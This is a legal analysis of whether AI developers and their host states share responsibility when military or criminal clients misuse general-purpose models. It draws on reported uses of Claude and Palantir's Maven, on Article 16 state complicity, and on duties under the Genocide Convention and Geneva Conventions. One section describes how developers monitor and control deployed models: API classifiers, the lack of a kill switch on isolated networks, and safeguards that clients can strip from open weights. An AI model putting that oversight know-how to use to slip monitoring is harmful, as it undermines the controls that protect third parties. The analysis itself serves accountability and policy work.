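# Duties of AI Developers and Their Host States to Prevent Misuse by Clients

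## How general-purpose AI reaches a client, and what a duty could mean

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks and are not built for a single client or use. The same model can translate a letter, plan a delivery route or sort through intercepted messages. Developers, the companies that train and supply these models, sell them to businesses, public bodies and armed forces. Some clients may do serious harm with them, for instance by planning an unlawful air strike or breaking into a hospital's computers. The client is primarily responsible for that harm. It is much less settled whether the developer, or the state from which it operates (the host state), shares the responsibility. Two established legal ideas could apply. Complicity is responsibility for knowingly helping another to commit a wrong. A duty to prevent requires reasonable steps to stop a wrong by someone else, and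 whoever owes the duty breaches it by failing to take them.

Armed forces already use commercial AI in war. *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a briefing from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports of industry-supplied AI in attacks in Gaza, Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran, though the number of public cases remains small. On Gaza, where Microsoft sold services to the Israeli military, the lawyer Bechrakis, in *Code of War*, cites reports that AI systems used surveillance data to generate large numbers of targets. In Ukraine, military forces have reportedly used defence software with built-in generative AI from the US company Palantir for real-time planning and surveillance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. US forces used Claude, a model from the American developer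 Anthropic, in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The most detailed account is of Iran, where the Pentagon chose priority targets with Maven, a Palantir system that has incorporated Claude since late 2024, in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Central Command used Claude to identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). These accounts are stronger evidence that soldiers used the models than that the models caused any unlawful death. When a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, officials blamed human error, and Klare writes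 that AI's role is unclear.

### The supply chain

Two other companies usually stand between the company that trains a model and the officer who uses it. A cloud company owns the data centres in which the model runs, and an integrator builds the model into a finished product, as Palantir did with Maven. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by both training models and running a cloud. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* starts the chain further back, with chip makers.

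When a model reaches a client through other companies, its developer may know little about how the client uses it. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work, through partner platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other contractors sell the government products that include Claude. A US official told Axios that after the Venezuelan operation, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic denied this and said that it had discussed only routine technical matters with industry partners. If the official is right, Anthropic had to ask a business partner how the military had used its model.

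SIPRI expects many AI products to need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from their suppliers after the sale, while they are in use. Armed forces without the technical knowledge to run a system themselves may rely on the supplier's advice in the middle of a conflict. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* notes that all the providers of frontier models (the most capable ones) are in one or two jurisdictions, and most militaries elsewhere depend on them in some way. A legal duty on very few host states could therefore affect a great deal of military use in other countries.

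### Four delivery modes

What a developer can see, and what it can switch off, depends mainly on where the model runs.

With an API (application programming interface), the model stays on servers the developer controls, and the client's software sends requests to it over the internet. Automated filters can check this traffic, and the developer can block a request or close the account. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Such limits can also affect public bodies, as in 2025, when some prompts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to the commercial model were refused until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

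In a dedicated cloud, the model runs in an environment separate from the developer's ordinary service, and the terms determine what the developer can see. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to prompts or answers. But the settings in AWS's *Data retention* range from keeping nothing to sharing traffic with the developer, and clients must accept the sharing setting to use certain models. For some models, AWS itself keeps traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that the retained material does not go to the developer, so AWS can hold evidence of misuse that the developer has never seen. AWS does reserve the right to share with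 the developer metrics from its classifiers, the programs that label content by type of harm.

OpenAI negotiated a quite different arrangement for its classified work with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own classifiers, keeps security-cleared staff involved and may end the contract if the government breaches it. This is OpenAI's own account, with extracts from the contract, and outsiders cannot easily check how the arrangement works in practice.

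When a model runs on an isolated network, the client or a contractor installs it on closed systems that the developer cannot reach. The district court's findings on Claude Gov are the most detailed public description of this arrangement. Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The developer has some influence before delivery, because it trains the model, and again later, because nobody can patch a model of this kind like ordinary software and the client must come back for the next one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026)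 reports that, in the litigation over Anthropic's limits on military use, the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model designed to refuse military tasks.

Developers have the least control over models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines, modify it and pass on copies. The developer cannot see this use or shut it off, but it can write conditions into the licence and decline to publish the next version. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that no effective method reliably kept commercial models from contributing to military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. That argument is strongest for downloadable weights, because the client can remove the developer's safeguards.

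### Complicity, prevention and company policy

Suppose a shopkeeper sells a ladder to a customer who has just said he means to burgle a house. The shopkeeper has knowingly helped, which is the core of complicity. A night watchman who sees the burglar climb the ladder and does nothing is at fault because his job obliged him to act, even though he did not help the burglar. A passer-by who sees the same thing and walks away usually breaks no law, because no rule required him to act.

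Complicity requires a contribution to the wrong and some degree of knowledge. A duty to prevent the wrong requires no contribution, but it applies only where a specific rule imposes it, so anyone who argues that a developer or host state has such a duty must identify the rule. The standard is usually due diligence, which means reasonable effort. Under that standard, a supplier that took proper steps but was still deceived would not be in breach.

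AI services fit this division awkwardly. A rifle seller hands over the weapon once, but an API client needs the developer's servers for every request. A developer that learns of misuse and does nothing therefore fails to stop the wrong and also keeps supplying the means. Its inaction could count as an omission or as continued help. With downloadable weights, the developer's help ends once the client has the file. If the developer learns of the misuse only afterwards, complicity is hard to argue, and the developer could do little to fulfil a duty to prevent.

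States and firms also answer to different bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies primarily to states and not to industry, as SIPRI researchers Bruun and Goussac stressed on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog in May 2026. They worry that armed forces will rely on suppliers to make military AI "lawful by design", when few suppliers advertise expertise in IHL. The websites and recruitment pages of the companies they list, including Palantir and Anthropic, largely lacked references to it. A host state can breach its international obligations by what it does, or fails to do, about a sale. A company is exposed mostly under national law, through prosecution, claims for damages or export rules, while international criminal law can apply to individual employees.

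A company's voluntary usage policy can bind the client as a term of contract, but it does not by itself give the people whom the client harms any rights, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In 2024 it replaced the ban with narrower limits, as Bechrakis recounts, and by 2026 it had an agreement with the Pentagon. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the leading international standard for company conduct, are much more demanding than most usage policies, but they are not binding law either.

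### What counts as misuse

IHL does not forbid the killing of enemy fighters, and it does not forbid software that helps to find them. Its central rules protect people who are not fighting:

- Those who plan an attack must aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.
- They must not attack even a military objective if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
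- They must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

IHL also prohibits torture, hostage-taking and the ill-treatment of prisoners. Human rights law continues to apply in wartime, and outside armed conflict it is the main international limit on how a state may use force against people or spy on them.

The same output can serve a lawful attack or an unlawful one. According to Bruun and Goussac, legal compliance depends on the system, how people use it and the circumstances. An officer might use a ranked list of phone calls to help confirm that a building houses a command post, or might order a strike on a family home based on that list alone.

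"Misuse" here means use that breaks international law or seriously harms third parties, which is different from a breach of the developer's terms of service. A ministry that runs its payroll through an account sold for translation may break the terms, but it harms nobody. Terms can also fail to prohibit misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither restriction would cover an unlawful strike ordered by a human commander or abusive surveillance of foreigners. The Pentagon's preferred wording, which allows all lawful uses, is closer to the legal standard but does not settle who decides what is lawful.

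### The example contract

The facts of real cases are often secret or disputed, so an invented sale is useful for testing the rules. Developer D operates from State H and sells API access to the defence ministry of State M. State M is fighting an armed conflict and says it wants the model for translation and logistics. Events then run as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Signing | D opens the ministry's account for translation and logistics |
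| Month 6 | The press reports that an intelligence unit of State M uses the model to rank intercepted civilian calls for targeting |
| Month 9 | D's monitoring flags traffic that matches the press reports |
| Month 10 | State M carries out unlawful strikes |

We assume here that the strikes broke IHL and that the ranking helped to select the targets. In a real case, State M would probably contest both points, and the uncertainty over Minab suggests that the ranking's role would be hard to prove.

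D's position changed with each date. At signing, the stated purpose was harmless and D perhaps had no reason to doubt it. From month 6 there was a public allegation, which officials in State H could read as easily as D could. From month 9 D also had signs of the alleged conduct in its own systems, and about a month to question the ministry, restrict the account or close it. On an isolated network, D would have had no flag at month 9, no account to close, and little information beyond what the newspapers printed.

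In a variant of the example, a private hacking group opens an API account with D in the name of a software firm and uses the model to break into hospital networks abroad. The press report, the flag and the harm come at the same intervals as before. Unless a government backs the group, no other state has committed a wrong that State H could have assisted, and IHL applies only if the intrusions are connected to an armed conflict. Ordinary criminal law still applies, and State H may have some duty to other states to take care over harmful activity that starts on its territory. D can close the account without a dispute with a foreign government.

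## When a state's help makes it complicit in another state's wrong

Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets out the general rule on complicity between states. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of independent legal experts, adopted the articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that Article 16 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding.

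Under Article 16, a state that "aids or assists another State" in breaking international law can be responsible for doing so. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, breaks the rule into four conditions:

- The state must give aid or assistance.
- The aid must have a sufficient link to the wrong.
- The state must have the required state of mind. The text refers to "knowledge of the circumstances", and lawyers disagree about how much knowledge that means and whether the helper must also intend the wrong.
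- The act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it.

A helping state is complicit only if the unlawful act happens. The state that commits the act remains primarily responsible, and the helper is responsible only for its own help. In its commentary on the articles, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), the ILC added that a helper need not compensate for a wrong that would clearly have happened anyway.

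### Whose act is the supply?

Article 16 concerns the conduct of states, but the supplier in the example contract, Developer D, is a private company. Under the rules on attribution, private conduct does not generally count as an act of a state, so State H does not assist State M merely because a company based in State H does.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. The ILC read "organ" broadly, to include local authorities and junior officials, as long as they act in an official capacity. The rule applies even when the organ is doing business. If State H's defence ministry bought access to D's model and passed it on to State M under an ordinary commercial contract, State H would be the supplier.

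Article 5 also covers bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm whose staff guard a prison. The ILC also gave the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as conduct of the state but whose ticket sales do not. D's sale of API access is much closer to selling tickets. D does not fall under Article 5 merely because State H's law permits its business as part of the general regulation of the economy.

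Under Article 8, a company's conduct becomes the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case about US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but the Court held that this did not make their abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though the ILC pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, namely which rules of IHL applied.

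State subsidies and defence contracts would not make D's sales acts of State H. Even state ownership is not enough unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result. Anthropic held Pentagon contracts and still refused to drop its limits on military use, so a government can be a major customer without directing the company. But if State H ordered D to open the ministry's account, for instance under emergency powers, D would be acting on State H's instructions, and opening the account would be an act of State H.

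Article 11 deals with conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first Iran's act, although Iran was at fault for failing to stop it. The continued occupation became Iran's act once the Iranian authorities approved it and decided to keep the hostages. Verbal approval is not normally enough. A minister in State H who welcomes D's contract as good news for an ally has not adopted it, but one who announces the service as State H's own contribution to State M's war effort has come much closer to doing so.

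The same rules apply to the buyer. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) that when state organs develop or acquire military AI, that conduct is already an act of the state. State M therefore cannot treat the model as D's responsibility alone. In Boutin's view, it must test what it buys for compliance with IHL, and neither secrecy nor technical complexity excuses it from doing so.

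### What State H may do itself

If D's sale is not an act of State H, a claim of complicity must rest on something State H's own officials did. Article 16 does not define aid. Lawyers generally read the term broadly, though it does not cover encouragement or moral support. Moynihan's examples include weapons, intelligence, the use of territory, technical help and export credit guarantees, by which a state promises to cover an exporter's loss if the buyer does not pay.

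| What State H does | Is it an act of State H? | Is it aid to State M? |
|---|---|---|
| Has no rule against the sale | There is only a failure to forbid | No, on the traditional view |
| Grants D an export licence | Yes | Disputed |
| Guarantees or finances the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Brokers the contract through its embassy | Yes | Probably, if the embassy does practical work and does not merely recommend D |
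| Buys access and passes it to State M | Yes | Yes |
| Orders D to supply State M | Yes, under Article 8 | Yes |

Licensing is the hard case, if State H requires a licence for API access at all. The argument for treating a licence as aid is that a licensing office is an organ of the state, granting a licence is a positive decision, and D could not lawfully supply the service without one. Article 16 also places no limit on the form that aid can take. Against this, a licence only removes a legal obstacle. State H hands over nothing, and its officials may understand the software much less well than D does. It is also odd that a state that examines each sale should risk complicity while a state that examines none does not. The answer is that the state that examines each sale had the chance to refuse.

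Lawyers argued over the same problem with conventional weapons long before AI. In *Complicity and beyond*, Boivin (2005) examined whether the ban on complicity is enough to require states to consider how recipients will use small arms. Later, Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged UK arms export licences for Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Rights Watch (UK) joined the case and argued that British licensing policy required ministers to check each decision against Article 16.

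In the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Preliminary Response to the Interveners' Submissions* (2017), the government accepted that Article 16 is customary law but denied that the licensing criteria included it, partly because customary law is not automatically part of English law. It also read Article 16 narrowly, arguing that aid meant substantial involvement and that omissions did not count. It did not argue that a granted licence is itself an omission, so its submission helps a state that merely failed to forbid a sale but leaves the position of a state that licensed one fairly open. The submission is one side's argument in a lawsuit, not a ruling.

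The exclusion of omissions comes from the ICJ's view in *Bosnia v. Serbia* that complicity requires positive action. James Crawford, who led the final years of the ILC's work on the articles, relied on that judgment to reach the same conclusion. Moynihan calls this the traditional view and lists several scholars who question it. One of them, Vaughan Lowe, gives the failure to apply mandatory sanctions as an example of aid. On Lowe's approach, State H might assist State M by not enforcing a UN embargo against D. Where no embargo or similar duty exists, it is hard to see how State H's silence could be aid on either view.

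An API client needs the supplier's servers for every request, so a licence for an API account keeps authorising new service every day. Renewing the licence after learning of misuse is plainly a new act by State H. If State H leaves the licence in force instead, its lawyers will call that an omission, while its critics will say that State H is still authorising the supply. No court appears to have decided this question.

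### How close the link must be

The ILC required aid to be "clearly linked" to the wrongful act. The aid need not be essential, but it must have "contributed significantly to that act". But the same commentary also describes aid that may be only an incidental factor and contribute to a minor degree. Moynihan notes the discrepancy and prefers the higher standard, because the ILC used the word "significantly" again in 2011, in its commentary on the parallel rule for international organisations. The weaker wording also appears in a passage about compensation, so it is a poor guide to the threshold for responsibility. The Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills also asked for a significant contribution and a clear causal connection.

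General support for a state that also breaks the law is therefore unlikely to be enough for complicity. Moynihan gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a state lends an airbase where another state's aircraft refuel on their way to an unlawful attack. The aircraft would struggle to reach the target without the base, so the contribution is significant. In the second, a state donates ten jeeps for traffic policing, which frees other jeeps that the recipient then uses to abuse a rebel group elsewhere. Moynihan doubts that the donation meets the test. If it did, it would be almost impossible to help any state without a completely clean record.

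A general-purpose model can be like the airbase or like the jeeps, depending on what the client does with it. Translation is usually harmless when State M's ministry uses the model for supply manuals. Even if this frees the ministry's own linguists to work on targeting, the link to the wrong is no closer than with the jeeps. But if the intelligence unit uses the model to translate intercepted calls, and its analysts pick people to attack from the transcripts, the same task becomes a step in selecting targets.

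With cloud storage, much depends on what data the ministry stores and whether it could store them elsewhere. Payroll records have no real link to an air strike. An archive of intercepted calls may be too large for State M's own servers, and if the ranking cannot run without that archive, the storage begins to resemble the airbase. The ILC gives "knowingly providing an essential facility" as an example of aid. A claimant would still need to show which unit used the archive and for which operations, and the client is likely to keep that secret.

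Target ranking has the most obvious link to the strikes, because its output is a list of people or places to consider attacking. But that link still has to be proved. If officers had chosen a house from drone footage before anyone opened the list, the ranking contributed little to that strike. State H could not escape responsibility simply by showing that another developer would have sold State M a similar model, since aid need not be essential. If the strikes would clearly have happened anyway, that would affect how much compensation State H owed.

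The link can also depend partly on what the helper knew. Moynihan observes that if a state knows the recipient will divert its resources to illegal purposes, that knowledge itself suggests a link between the aid and the wrong. The ILC wrote that a state without that knowledge should not have to assume the risk that its aid will be diverted.

### Would the act be wrongful for State H too?

Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrong is responsible only if the conduct breaks a rule that also binds the helping state. This requirement is usually met for unlawful strikes, because the bans on attacking civilians and on excessive civilian harm are customary law and bind both states. It can be harder to meet for surveillance. If State M used the model to read its citizens' messages in breach of a regional human rights treaty that State H had not joined, State H would be responsible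 only if the same conduct also broke a rule binding on State H.

### Boutin's analysis and the lack of cases

Boutin applies Article 16 to military AI in two settings, coalitions and exports. In a coalition, one state may use AI to suggest targets that its partner is supposed to verify. If the partner attacks without adequate human approval, the first state can become responsible once it learns of this, for example because mistakes keep recurring. In the export setting, a state that is not itself at war could be responsible if it knowingly transfers AI technology to a state that uses it to violate international law. Boutin's examples are weapons, target acquisition software and surveillance tools, which are much more closely linked to possible violations than a general-purpose model is.

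The analysis is convincing where one government supplies another. It is less helpful for D's sale, because Boutin discusses private developers separately, under the state's duties to regulate them. Another of Boutin's illustrations, in which coalition partners know that one member's AI system produces biased results and let its use continue, is also harder to fit within Article 16. On the traditional view, letting it continue is an omission, so the partners would be complicit only if they also gave some positive help. They might still breach a separate duty to ensure respect for IHL.

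Those who doubt that Article 16 restrains states in practice can point to how rarely international tribunals have decided cases under it. The United Nations counted 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts and other bodies had referred to the articles or the commentary. Only two decisions appear under Article 16, and neither held a state responsible for assisting another. In the first, a World Trade Organization panel had already found that the textile restrictions in dispute were Turkey's own measures. In the second, *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ used Article 16 only to help interpret the word "complicity" in the Genocide Convention. Six years after the count ended, Moynihan still found a lack of case law.

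Part of the reason is procedural. The ICJ will not rule on a claim if it must first decide whether an absent state acted lawfully, unless that state consents. A case against State H would normally require a finding that State M's strikes were unlawful, so State M could often block it by withholding consent. The ILC thought that this would not prevent every case, and noted that states can still make diplomatic protests. They have done so for decades. In 1984 Iran accused the United Kingdom of supplying Iraq with aid that included chemical weapons, and the United Kingdom replied that it had no chemical weapons and had supplied none. Two years later Libya blamed the United Kingdom for letting US aircraft use British bases to bomb Tripoli, and the United Kingdom replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. In both disputes the United Kingdom contested the facts or the lawfulness of the main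 act, and did not claim that states are free to help one another break the law. Its replies are reasonable evidence that states accept the rule, but they don't show much about where the rule's limits lie.

### Serious breaches and Article 41(2)

Article 41(2) imposes a further duty on other states when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ILC's examples include the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, apartheid and torture, and the ILC thought the basic rules of IHL also qualify. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic. Other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or "render aid or assistance in maintaining that situation".

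This rule differs from Article 16 in two ways that matter for AI services. It covers help given after the original wrong, such as support for an occupation that began with an unlawful invasion. It also does not mention knowledge, because the ILC found it hardly conceivable that a state would not have noticed such a breach.

Supplying general-purpose tools may be more likely to breach Article 41(2) than Article 16, because the aid only has to help maintain an unlawful situation and need not contribute to a particular attack. Suppose State M had annexed territory by force and State H bought D's service for the administration there. Storing residents' files or translating orders to the local police could help keep the annexation in place, even if nobody used the model to select a target. However, when the ICJ held that South Africa's rule over Namibia was illegal, it added that non-recognition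 should not harm the inhabitants, for instance by invalidating the registration of births and marriages. State H could argue by analogy that software for a civil registry or a hospital should remain available. As with Article 16, the duty falls on State H and not on D, so a purely private sale does not breach it.

The strikes in the example contract probably fall outside Article 41(2) unless they were part of a wider pattern. They broke basic rules of IHL, but a claimant would have to show that the breach was gross or systematic and identify a continuing situation that State H's help maintained.

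### The example contract

Suppose State H licensed D's sale at signing and guaranteed the payments. The guarantee is aid, and the licence may be too. Neither makes State H complicit on the facts at that date, because State M had asked for translation and logistics, and State H had no sign that State M wanted anything else.

The press report in month 6 changes what State H can be expected to know, although it is disputed whether a newspaper allegation amounts to the knowledge that Article 16 requires. If State H extends the guarantee in month 7, it gives new aid after the allegation has been published. D's flag in month 9 adds to State H's knowledge only if D passes it on. A claimant would then have to connect the guarantee to the strikes in month 10 by showing that the guarantee kept the account open while the intelligence unit was using it. We have already assumed that the ranking helped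 to select the targets. The last condition is easily met, since the same strikes would have been unlawful if State H had carried them out.

On the traditional view, the claim fails at the outset if State H merely had no law against the sale. The claim also depends on how the model was delivered. If State M had downloaded the weights, State H's last positive act might have come months before anyone suspected misuse. But every visit after month 6 would have been further assistance by a state organ if State H's military technicians had been maintaining the model on State M's isolated network.

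Article 16 applies only to help for "another State", so it does not cover help to the hacking group, which is a private gang. An analysis in Just Security considers whether the rule also applies to state support for organised armed groups, but a gang that breaks into hospital networks for money is unlikely to be one. If a third state had instructed or controlled the hackers, the intrusions would be that state's acts under Article 8, and State H could in principle be complicit in them. State H would still need to have given positive help of its own, and here it only allowed D to trade.

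## When a state must act to prevent violations by others

State H does not give aid under Article 16 merely by letting Developer D trade. It may still be responsible for failing to stop the harm if a specific rule required it to try. The main candidates are the duties to prevent genocide, to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, and not to let its territory be used to harm other states.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | What State H must do | Whose conduct it covers |
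|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, Article I | A serious risk of genocide that State H knows or should know about | Use all means reasonably available to prevent it | Anyone State H can influence, in any country |
| Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions | A foreseeable risk of violations in an armed conflict | Take reasonable measures to secure compliance | People and companies under State H's jurisdiction; foreign states only on a disputed reading |
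| Customary duty over territory | Knowledge that someone is using State H's territory to harm another state | Take reasonable steps to stop it | Anyone using the territory, including private groups |

### Genocide: *Bosnia v. Serbia*

States that join the 1948 Genocide Convention undertake in Article I to prevent and punish genocide. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ held that this undertaking imposes a duty of its own. Before that ruling, lawyers could argue that it merely introduced the more specific articles that follow.

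In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered some 8,000 mostly Muslim men and boys (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). Bosnia blamed the government in Belgrade, which had supported the Bosnian Serbs throughout the war. The ICJ found that the massacre was genocide but not Serbia's own act, because the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of the Yugoslav state and Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade instructed or controlled the operation.

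The judges accepted that Belgrade's political, military and financial aid was substantial and continued during the massacre, and they had little doubt that the killers used resources from it. They still cleared Serbia of complicity by 11 votes to 4, because an accomplice must at least know that the main perpetrator intends to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb leaders decided to kill the men only shortly before the killing began, and Bosnia could not conclusively show that Belgrade knew of the decision while it was still supplying aid.

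By 12 votes to 3, the same judges held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide. For this duty, it is enough that a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk. Serbia could hardly have missed the risk once the troops moved on Srebrenica. It had closer ties to the Bosnian Serb leaders than any other government, and since 1993 it had been under an ICJ order to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Serbia could not show that it had taken any step to do so. It did not matter whether an attempt would have worked, because the duty is to try with the means available.

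Bosnia won on this point, but the ICJ refused compensation because it saw no "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's inaction and the deaths, and it treated its declaration as enough satisfaction (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

The duty has no territorial limit, so a state far from the killing can owe it. If State M were using D's model to prepare a genocide, State H could not defend itself by saying that it had never given any aid. Ordering D to suspend the account would be an obvious step. But Article I covers only genocide, and the judges warned that they were not setting a test for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. The strikes in the example contract were unlawful, but nothing suggests that State M meant to destroy a protected group, so Article I does not help the victims.

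### What the Myanmar judgment adds

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held by 9 votes to 6 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. The judges also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* describes these individuals as civilians who had joined the attacks and whom Myanmar did nothing to restrain.

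That finding concerns people on Myanmar's territory who attacked alongside its soldiers. No ally or arms supplier of Myanmar was a respondent, so the ICJ did not decide whether any third state had failed in its duty. *Bosnia v. Serbia* is still the closest precedent for State H.

The case could affect third states indirectly. A claim that a state failed to prevent genocide usually requires proof that genocide occurred, and the majority seems to have made this somewhat easier to prove. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), writes that the majority still required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but applied this test more flexibly than before. Six judges dissented on this point, and Milanovic expects the disagreement to matter in pending cases.

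A state can also sue without being injured itself. The International Court of Justice (2022) let The Gambia's case proceed because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide. A state with no connection to State M's war could therefore bring a similar claim against State H, as long as both had accepted the court's jurisdiction under the convention.

### "To ensure respect": Common Article 1

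Common Article 1, which opens each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers far more conduct than the Genocide Convention does. In it, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions "in all circumstances". A state must at least control its own forces. The dispute is over whether it must also respond to violations by other states in wars it is not fighting.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, thinks that states must act to prevent violations by others. In commentaries published since 2016, it divides this duty in two. A state must not encourage or assist violations, which includes not transferring weapons if it expects, based on facts or past patterns, that the recipient will use them unlawfully. It must also do what it reasonably can to prevent and end violations. The ICRC's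 study of customary law has a similar rule that states must "exert their influence, to the degree possible". The International Court of Justice has given this reading some support. In 1986 it held that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate international humanitarian law. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, it went further, saying that every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure compliance, whether or not it is a party to the conflict.

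Some states reject the wider duty. In 2016 the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that the United States did not share this "expansive interpretation", although it encouraged other states to comply as a matter of policy. Those who agree with the US position rely on the drafting history, which suggests that delegates in 1949 were mostly thinking of a state's own population. Judge Kooijmans made the same point in 2004 and complained that the ICJ had not explained its conclusion. Another objection is practical: nearly every state has joined the conventions, so on the ICRC's reading nearly every state has legal duties in every war.

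The ICRC's reading has more authority behind it, but the ICJ's decisions are thinly reasoned, and the states that object include major suppliers of arms and AI. Some governments take a position in between. Germany's lawyer Anne Peters told the ICJ in 2024 that states must use their influence on the parties to a conflict, but that Common Article 1 contains no general ban on giving them military support. *Lack of plausibility* (Peters 2024), the written text of that speech, argues that even the broadest plausible reading requires only a proper risk assessment before a state approves military exports. Peters argued that a wider ban would stop states from helping a country defend itself.

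Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, an article from July 2026, applies the provision to AI and avoids part of this dispute. Roscini, a professor of international law at the University of Westminster, starts with the state's duty over people and companies under its own jurisdiction. A state should take reasonable measures to ensure that technology companies do not contribute to violations of IHL. Roscini suggests several:

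- Legislation should require those who design military AI to assess it against IHL and to reduce foreseeable risks, such as inaccurate training data.
- Public contracts should require proof of testing and continued monitoring after delivery.
- Developers should have to tell military users what a system cannot do reliably.
- Before it authorises an export, the state must assess whether there is a foreseeable risk that the recipient will use the technology to violate IHL.

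This would matter a great deal to State H, because D is plainly under its jurisdiction. State H would have to regulate D's foreign sales even if Common Article 1 did not require it to prevent violations by State M. But one step in the argument is weak, because a developer far from the battlefield rarely violates the Geneva Conventions itself. Roscini wants State H to prevent D from contributing to State M's violations, and the United States could reply that this is still the wider duty, applied through the company. Roscini cites no case in which a court or government has applied Common Article 1 to an AI company, so the suggestions are best read as a proposal based on the accepted core of the duty.

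Roscini then assumes, without argument, that the duty extends to foreign states. On that assumption, State H must not transfer AI systems, expertise, operational data or intelligence where there is a foreseeable risk that the recipient will use them to breach IHL. It must also use whatever lawful influence it has to stop violations that involve AI. Foreseeable risk is a much lower threshold than the knowledge that Article 16 requires. It may be too low for a general-purpose model, since almost any army could foreseeably misuse a translation tool at some point. But Roscini's standard is due diligence, so a state need not ban every sale.

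When the example contract was signed, State H would have had little to examine beyond State M's general record in the war. After the press report in month 6, the risk was specific. On the ICRC's reading, State H should then at least have questioned State M and checked whether D was still supplying the intelligence unit. On the US reading, State H had no such duty regarding State M's conduct.

### *Nicaragua v. Germany*

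The ICJ may soon have to say more about both treaties. On 1 March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany over its support for Israel during the war in Gaza. According to the ICJ's *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2025), Nicaragua claims that Germany is "facilitating the commission of genocide" and has in any case failed to prevent it. Nicaragua also relies on the Geneva Conventions and objects to Germany's decision to stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Israel, which denies genocide and says it respects international law, is not a party to the case.

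Nicaragua asked for urgent orders while the case continued. Germany answered that it had pressed Israel to allow in more aid, warned it against a ground offensive in Rafah, and checked every arms export under strict rules. Peters also stressed that officials judge the particular item, and that a batch of helmets might pose no risk. That argument would be harder to make about a general-purpose model, because State M's ministry can buy one for translation and use it to rank targets the next day.

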